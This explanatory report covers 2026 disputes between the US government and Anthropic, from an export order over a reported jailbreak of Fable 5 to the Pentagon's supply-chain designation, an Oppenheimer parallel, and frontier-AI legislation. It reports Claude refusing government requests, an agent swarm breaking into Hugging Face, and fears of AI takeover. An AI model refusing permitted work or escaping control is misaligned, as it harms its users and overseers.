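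Anthropic replied the same evening that the weakness was narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the flaws the technique had uncovered in other software as few, minor and already known. The company argued that withdrawing models over such weaknesses would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix a problem and said it had contacted the White House within 15 minutes of officials trying to reach its executives.

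Later that month Anthropic reported that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how someone might exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If these results are right, the order did not keep that particular ability from foreigners.

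Independent opinion on the technical question mostly favoured Anthropic. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who had reviewed the findings and said Amazon's staff were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". But Anthropic carried out the comparison itself, and outsiders could not check it against the government's unpublished evidence. The company also stressed that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. A post on the forum LessWrong, *American government takes down Claude Fable*, objects that an attacker might not need one and could switch between narrow techniques. A minor weakness doesn't show whether the safeguards as a whole were good enough.

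The accounts of Anthropic's conduct conflict less than they first appear to. Anthropic's side denies refusing to fix the weakness but does not claim that the company agreed to withdraw the model. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market. The company probably declined to shut the model down within 90 minutes but remained willing to discuss a repair. Whether that was reckless depends on how serious the weakness was and how much officials had told the company about it, both of which are disputed.

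Amazon also had conflicting interests when it warned about Anthropic's product. It profits when Anthropic does well, which makes the warning more credible, but it develops competing models.

### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Lutnick's order allowed Americans to keep using Fable 5. But a deemed export depends on a person's citizenship or residence status rather than their location, so Anthropic could not comply by blocking internet addresses outside the United States. A French student in Boston, for example, would still have had access. The company would have had to check every user's status, and it had no reliable way to do that immediately. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, including people who might have helped to repair the weakness.

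Business customers made the problem harder because many had built the models into their own software, which sent requests automatically on behalf of employees and clients. Anthropic could not have determined on a Friday evening which of its customers' tools could call Fable 5 and whether foreign staff or contractors used them, even indirectly. In a note published by Mondaq (2026), a law firm advised companies to find out both.

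Reddie suggests that the complete shutdown might also have served a political purpose for Anthropic, presumably because it made obvious how disruptive the order was. The company could perhaps have kept serving a few customers whose users it could verify. But each mistake could have brought criminal penalties, so switching everything off was the cautious choice.

*The Anthropic episode*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that officials probably wanted to deal with a safety problem and that the rule about foreigners came with the only legal tool immediately available. Earlier on 12 June, the administration had asked Anthropic to take the models down for everyone, which fits that explanation.

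### The legal authority

The Commerce Department relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation under the act lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

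Officials call such a notice an "is informed" letter. It takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. The regulation concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but the order applied to every foreign national in the world.

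The main legal question is whether letting someone use a model remotely counts as an export. The model's weights stay on the developer's servers, and the user receives only answers. The Commerce Department published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and the law firm Mayer Brown notes that they were still on the department's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not cover it.

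The government has some arguments on its side. Developers complain that foreign competitors copy their models by asking huge numbers of questions and training new models on the answers, so access to a model can give away part of the technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, adds that the law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. An answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might count as technology. He found the legal basis plausible but doubted that it could justify a ban on all foreign access unless Anthropic's safeguards really were inadequate.

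### The return of the models

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for an approved list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, including their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change both the list and the licence requirement. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline longer because it was meant for the public.

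On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

Anthropic's one technical change before the return was to train a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company conceded that the classifier would also interrupt harmless programming work more often. Fable 5 would pass the interrupted work to an older model.

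It also made several commitments to the government:

- early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- staff to work alongside government testers
- prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- research teams and computing power for joint work on security
- help in developing a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

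Anthropic said that some of these promises continued existing work. Lutnick's June letter recorded a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that it was unclear which changes had satisfied the department. It is therefore hard to tell which promises were conditions for lifting the order and which Anthropic offered to improve relations.

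Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for judging jailbreaks. The draft criteria are how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, based on Anthropic's own test results. An agreed scale would have made the June dispute between officials and the company more specific.

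### Notice, evidence and appeal

Anthropic says the letter came four and a half hours after the telephone call. The order took effect immediately. In a letter on 18 June, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether the company had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem before the order was issued. They also asked whether the department had followed the steps that the 2018 act requires, including public notice, before it identifies an emerging technology.

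Lutnick cited the danger of foreign military intelligence but gave no technical evidence for it. Anthropic said officials had described the weakness only verbally. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. When asked who did the analysis, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The department has not published an assessment that explains the difference.

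Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to. Defence, State and Energy officials normally help decide export licence applications, so granting Anthropic a licence could have involved more scrutiny than imposing the requirement for one.

Lutnick explained how Anthropic could apply for a licence. If the department refused, the company could appeal to the official in charge of the same bureau. The 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the law companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies in court, but courts can still consider claims that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. The act does not offer the kind of compensation available to inventors under secrecy orders.

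A Fable 5 customer, the legal software company Legion LegalTech, sued instead on 23 June, according to The Next Web (2026). The company, which had employees in Canada, argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026), so the court never decided whether using a hosted model counts as an export.

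The government can therefore still threaten to use the same power, including against companies that decline voluntary testing. Kessler told the committee that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the procedure in the June executive order.

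## Government penalties on experts and companies that set limits

A government can punish critics without forbidding them to speak by taking away something they depend on. It can revoke an adviser's security clearance, cancel a company's contracts or, as with the Fable 5 order, cut off access to customers. J. Robert Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954, less than five years after he advised against building the hydrogen bomb. In 2026 Anthropic lost its military business after refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for two purposes. Officials cited security in both cases, and critics called the actions punishment for dissent.

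American law protects contractors better than it protects advisers. Keen Umbehr collected rubbish for a county in Kansas and often criticised its commissioners, who ended his contract. In his case, the Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that a government may not end a contract in retaliation for speech on public matters, although courts must weigh the speech against the government's interests as a customer. The Court said in 1988, however, that nobody has a right to a security clearance, and judges rarely question the government's reasons for refusing one.

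### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, Edward Teller, a physicist, and Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, pressed for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Such a bomb gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms and could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. The commission asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, for an opinion.

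Eight of the nine members met at the end of October, and all eight opposed a crash programme. They gave the bomb a better than even chance of working within five years, but nobody had a sound design. The bomb would also need tritium, a rare form of hydrogen. A reactor can use a spare neutron to make either one atom of tritium or one of plutonium, and a plutonium atom is about 80 times heavier, so making a kilogram of tritium would mean giving up about 80 kilograms of plutonium, enough for roughly a dozen bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

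The members also had moral objections. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the United States should never build a weapon that might become an instrument of genocide. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" and suggested asking other countries to promise not to develop one. Glenn Seaborg, who was abroad, had written beforehand that he would reluctantly support the work.

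The commissioners sided with the committee by three votes to two, but military leaders and influential members of Congress wanted the hydrogen bomb. On 31 January 1950 President Truman met three senior advisers for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Soviet Union could build one. They said it could, and he ordered the work to continue.

Calculations later that year showed the existing design would probably fail. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found one that worked, and Oppenheimer then supported developing it. The United States tested a bomb of this type in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one three years later.

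Historians still disagree about the advice. Herbert York, a weapons physicist, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have followed it, because it had enough atomic bombs to deter an attack while it caught up with any Soviet breakthrough. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or stupidity. The two views are compatible, since restraint might have been safe for the United States without stopping the Soviet Union.

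### The Oppenheimer hearing

In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that J. Robert Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to keep secrets from Oppenheimer while they investigated. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, let Oppenheimer choose between resigning and a hearing, and he chose the hearing. The commission listed 24 allegations. The first 23 concerned his communist associations and related conduct, and the last concerned the hydrogen bomb.

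The security allegations had some substance. Oppenheimer's wife, his brother and a former girlfriend had all belonged to the Communist Party. In early 1943 a friend, Haakon Chevalier, told him that an engineer they knew could pass information to Soviet officials. Oppenheimer refused, but he waited months to report the approach. He then gave security officers a false account that hid Chevalier's name, and he admitted at the hearing that it was a "cock-and-bull story".

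However, the commission had already reviewed most of this in 1947 and let Oppenheimer keep his clearance. Strauss, then a commissioner, had agreed. The main change since then was Oppenheimer's position on weapons policy. The 24th allegation was that he had kept opposing the hydrogen bomb after Truman's decision and had persuaded other scientists not to work on it.

The hearing lasted from 12 April to 6 May 1954. A three-member board found that Oppenheimer was loyal and discreet with secrets, but advised by two votes to one against restoring his clearance. The majority did not find that he had talked scientists out of joining the hydrogen bomb programme, but described his conduct towards it as disturbing. The commission then voted four to one against him. It cited his false statements and his associations as reasons, and did not cite his advice on the hydrogen bomb.

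The Atomic Energy Commission decided not to restore Oppenheimer's security clearance on 29 June 1954, the day before his consulting contract expired. If the commission had only wanted to keep secrets from him, it could have let the contract lapse and stopped consulting him. The Atomic Energy Act made nearly all nuclear weapons data secret, so without clearance he could no longer advise the government on the subject he knew best.

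The hearing was unfair. The FBI tapped Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed reports to Strauss. The commission's lawyer used classified documents that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see. But the 1949 advice was probably not enough by itself to end a career. None of the other signers lost a clearance over it, and Rabi succeeded Oppenheimer as the committee's chairman. Oppenheimer was unusual in having great influence, powerful enemies, and an old security file that they could use against him.

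In December 2022 the Energy Secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision to revoke J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance because the process was biased and broke the commission's own rules. She did not rule on whether he should have kept his clearance. Historians still disagree about whether he had been a Communist Party member. Gregg Herken concluded in *Brotherhood of the Bomb* (2002) that Oppenheimer had belonged to a secret party group, while Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin, in *American Prometheus* (2005), did not think the evidence showed that he had been a member.

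Bird and Sherwin argue that the Oppenheimer case taught scientists to serve the government as experts on narrow technical questions and to avoid challenging its policies. But hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos protested against the ruling, and many physicists shunned Teller for testifying against Oppenheimer. *In Sputnik's Shadow* (2008), by the historian Zuoyue Wang, describes how a committee of presidential science advisers, formed in 1957, questioned expensive weapons and supported a ban on nuclear tests. The case therefore did not silence all advisers for long, but it is harder to know how many scientists never took such jobs because of it.

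### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let military users do things its ordinary customers could not, such as analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding.

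According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, while the company's restrictions on use were in force. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two.

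Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. He also argued that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. For instance, an agency can lawfully buy commercial records of people's movements, and an AI model could turn millions of them into profiles of individuals.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February 2026 that the Pentagon had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute was therefore mainly about who would decide in doubtful cases. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception.

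On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5pm on the 27th to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

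The government answered with four measures, each with a different reach.

| Measure | What it barred | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | All federal agencies from using Anthropic's technology | Blocked |
| Hegseth's order, 27 February | Military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic | Blocked |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, 3 March | Anthropic's products in military national security systems | Struck down |
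| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, 3 March | Anthropic's products in the Pentagon's supply chain, including contractors' work for it | Upheld, with a request for rehearing pending |

President Trump and Hegseth announced the first two measures on social media. Trump gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase Claude out. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and said he thought they were "very close".

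The designation cost Anthropic far more than the contract was worth. The company estimates its lost business at billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

### Two statutes with different wording

Congress passed the law behind § 3252 in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers would tamper with military computer systems. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, the law behind § 4713, covers more agencies and lists similar acts, but it refers to "any person" instead of "an adversary" and uses "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert".

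The laws also send disputes to different courts. Anthropic challenged the § 3252 designation and Trump's and Hegseth's orders before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, but had to take the § 4713 designation directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, that court declined to suspend the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

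### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on three separate grounds, each sufficient on its own (National Law Review, *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*, 2026).

The most important claim was retaliation. A company that claims retaliation has to show that the First Amendment protected its speech and that the speech was a substantial reason for the government's action. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same anyway. Lin relied partly on a four-page memorandum in which Michael wrote that Anthropic's risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The memorandum was the only document that set out the government's reasons. Lin rejected the government's argument that statements connected with contract negotiations were not protected, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain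 Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by announcing the bans without giving the company notice or a chance to reply. A reply might have mattered, because Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations, but the company has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

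Lin's remaining ground was that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition in § 3252, and that Hegseth had skipped required steps and had not explained why a milder measure would not work. She also said the law did not let him bar contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated matters. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still buy AI from another company.

### The appeals court's ruling

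On 25 September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the § 4713 designation. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic ਨੂੰ ਵੱਡਾ ਝਟਕਾ* (2026) reported that the majority did not dispute Lin's result under the other law or doubt Anthropic's good faith. But Katsas read "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control, so a company could be a risk without intending any harm. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes a passage from the company's petition saying that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

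On this reading, the Pentagon needed only a reasonable fear that Claude would refuse important work. The evidence, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), was that Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks and that Claude had more than once refused requests from government users. The company and the Pentagon had also argued about whether their contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Katsas wrote that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail.

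Lin's account makes both incidents look less serious. The refusals she describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The argument about the operation began with an Anthropic executive's comment to a software supplier, and before the designation Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The Pentagon also tests each model before installing it, which should reveal many refusals but could miss a rare one in an unfamiliar situation.

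Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), she thought the 2018 law, like the older one, required malicious intent and so could not apply to Anthropic. Judges often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list by the specific items before it, and "sabotage" and "maliciously" both imply bad intent. The words "any person" support the majority, since they suggest Congress wanted the newer law to reach beyond enemies.

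The majority's reading could cover many products. For example, a drone maker that programs its aircraft not to fly near airports is controlling how they operate, although officials would still need a reasonable national security concern to exclude the company. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objects that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. CCIA is a trade association that represents technology companies that would face this uncertainty.

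### Whether it was retaliation

The two courts can both be right about the statutes they applied, but they disagree about the government's motive. The majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential.

Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February supports the majority, because he threatened designation if the company refused the clause and did not demand that it stop criticising. Anthropic could probably have avoided the designation by signing, even if Amodei had kept writing about the dangers of AI. Michael's memorandum supports Lin, because he counted the company's dealings with the press as part of the risk. The orders of 27 February also support Lin, because they went much further than a worry about Claude's reliability could explain. Hegseth's order would have prevented a military contractor from using Claude even for its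 payroll.

Lin also pointed out that officials kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation and sought to use its Mythos model. This is strong evidence that they did not fear sabotage, but weaker evidence against the concern that persuaded the appeals court, because the Pentagon could want Claude's abilities and still worry that it would refuse some tasks.

Most likely, the refusal started the dispute and anger at the company's public stance made the response harsher. If so, the narrower § 4713 designation is easier to defend than the two orders.

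### The appeals in December 2026

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor. The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no broad legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By early December the court had not announced a decision. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

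In San Francisco, the government appealed the temporary order that Lin issued in March, as Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Lin made the order permanent in August and refused even a brief delay. Other federal agencies may therefore use Claude, but the Pentagon can keep removing it.

A think tank aligned with Trump urged the court not to rehear the case, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier models (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Supporters of a rehearing include former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

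### What rival companies agreed to

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised the same concerns. xAI had reportedly already agreed to all lawful uses of its models on classified systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic.

Altman said OpenAI's agreement contained the same two principles. The contract allowed the models to be used for all lawful purposes and referred to existing laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance and on human control of weapons. After criticism, the two sides added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans. OpenAI kept control of its safety systems and supplied its models only through the cloud.

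The difference between the two companies' terms would matter most if the rules changed. OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons applied where law or policy already required human control, so the Pentagon could loosen it by rewriting its policy. Anthropic's limit would have remained until the company agreed to remove it. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo, though he was writing about a competitor that had just replaced his company.

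In March, some Google and OpenAI employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the government, a customer of both their companies. In April, Google reportedly agreed to let its technology be used for "any lawful government purpose."

### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that a buyer may refuse a tool that might not work when soldiers need it. A commander can't stop during an attack to ask a company whether a use breaks its rules. The government also answers to voters and courts for how it fights, whereas a company answers mainly to its owners. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

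This argument can justify both cancelling Anthropic's contract and keeping Claude out of products that contractors sell to the military. Contractors build Claude into those products, so the Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic and still depend on its model.

Anthropic's best argument is that procurement law exists to protect what the government buys, and officials may not use it to punish a supplier for its opinions. The company had told the government that its product was unsafe for a particular use, which a buyer of weapons needs to know. If officials can respond by damaging the rest of the supplier's business, other suppliers have a reason to keep quiet about their products' faults.

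The argument is weaker for surveillance. Anthropic objected that Claude might collect more than its users intended, but also that the law permitted too much. Elected officials can reasonably say that Congress should decide what surveillance is lawful. They could have acted on that view by choosing another supplier, as Amodei had offered to help them do.

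## Legislatures' answers to AI developers' calls for binding limits

In 2023 the head of OpenAI asked Congress to license AI developers, and in 2026 the head of Anthropic asked it to let officials stop a model's training. By early December 2026 Congress had done neither. California, New York and the European Union had passed binding laws on frontier models, but the companies had fought some of the bills and helped soften others.

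### Requests from 2023 to September 2026

At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Altman warned of significant harm to the world and asked for a federal agency that would license the development of models above some level of capability and could revoke those licences. The agency would set safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself onto other computers, and independent auditors would check that companies met them.

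Six days later, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever's *Governance of superintelligence* suggested an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy and a yearly limit on how fast the most capable models could improve. The three thought that trying to stop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be risky, and that stopping it would require something like worldwide surveillance.

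On 30 May, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the non-profit Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no policy, which made it easy for competitors to sign but left lawmakers without a proposal to vote on.

Altman later changed his position, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a powerful model would be "disastrous" for American leadership. Licensing a developer differs somewhat from approving each model, but the agency he wanted in 2023 probably could not have worked without some control over releases.

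In July 2026 employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei took up the phrase in his September essay. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of that time.

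He proposed three steps:

- each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress
- democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Altman promised the same. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", though International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* points out that Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres. Amodei conceded that companies would need government support for some kinds of coordination. Competitors who agree among themselves to delay their products may break antitrust law.

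### The two essays of 30 November

In his second essay Amodei asked for legislation that would apply to companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out its five principles:

- Risk assessment: a company assesses the risks before it starts training a new frontier model, before it uses the model internally and before it releases it. It also discloses serious incidents.
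- Testing and auditing: a government body, or an outside one that the government has approved, examines the model. If the model poses an unacceptable risk, officials can block its release, its training or its use inside the company, following a clear procedure.
- Embedded evaluators: independent evaluators check safety work from inside the company.
- A waiting period: a company waits about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. The regulator can extend the wait.
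- Standards that rise with capability: officials can block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a set level of capability if the company's safety and security fall short of the standard for that level.

To intervene under the testing principle, officials would need evidence that a particular model is too dangerous. Under the capability principle, they would need to show only that the model is powerful and the safeguards are inadequate, which is easier to prove if nobody yet knows how to test a model for every danger.

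The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without human involvement. Anthropic is trying out a shorter version that lasts 14 days from the end of training. If it finished training a model on 1 January 2027, the model could work on a successor from 15 January under this rule. Until then, researchers could use the model for safety work. A law that counted from the same day would make the company wait until at least 2 March, or until 1 April with the 90-day period.

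How much the legal wait would slow a company depends on how often it trains new models. A company that trained one every six months would be unable to use its newest model for capability research for a third to half of the time. It could still use the previous model, so the loss would be small if the two were similar.

The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the principles of Dario Amodei's plan but doubts that risk assessments and audits would have much force, because a company could write a report that satisfied the law without revealing much. He writes that Anthropic itself has one safety framework for California's law and another that it treats as its real policy. Others object that the plan permits too much. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator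 Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei considers a halt infeasible, and undesirable because authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, calls for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which can change over time. It also calls for requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

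OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next words of a passage the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives each one in four has a perplexity of 4. Calculating the score takes little computing power, but the result depends on the test passage and on how a model divides text into pieces, so companies would have to agree on both. The score also doesn't measure whether a model can hack a power station. OpenAI proposes using it alongside other tests.

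The essay does not ask for a law or specify who would enforce the limits or how high they should be. Amodei's request is therefore much closer to something a legislature could pass. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told Axios that week that there was "no path forward without regulation" (reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

### What the companies did about actual bills

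A company's response to a particular bill is better evidence of what it will accept than an essay is, because a bill has deadlines and penalties.

| Law | What it requires | Who must comply | Maximum penalty | Where developers stood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Safety plan, ability to shut a model down, yearly outside audit, no release at unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Developers of models that cost over $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations to train | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations | OpenAI, Google and Meta against; Anthropic cautiously favourable after amendments; Musk in favour |
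| California SB 53 (2025) | Published safety framework and model reports, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | $1 million per violation | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI wanted federal or EU compliance to count instead |
| New York RAISE Act (signed 2025, amended 2026) | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Large frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version but wanted a federal law |
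| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Testing, reduction of serious risks, incident reports, cybersecurity | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, and others the Commission designates | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice; xAI signed only its safety chapter; Meta refused |

SB 1047 was the American bill closest to what Amodei now wants. In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to remove a proposed state agency and to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, and Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Two years later he asks for officials who can intervene before harm occurs, and argues that liability afterwards is not enough. This shift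 is consistent with his view that the models have become much more dangerous, but Anthropic had helped to weaken the kind of power it later requested.

OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, telling legislators that Congress, rather than a state, should regulate frontier models. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, publicly asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. He vetoed it in September, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than on how people used them.

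A year after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. It does not require outside audits or ban the release of dangerous models. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined at most $1 million per violation under SB 53, compared with $600 million under the EU AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of revenue.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill was stricter than California's law, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

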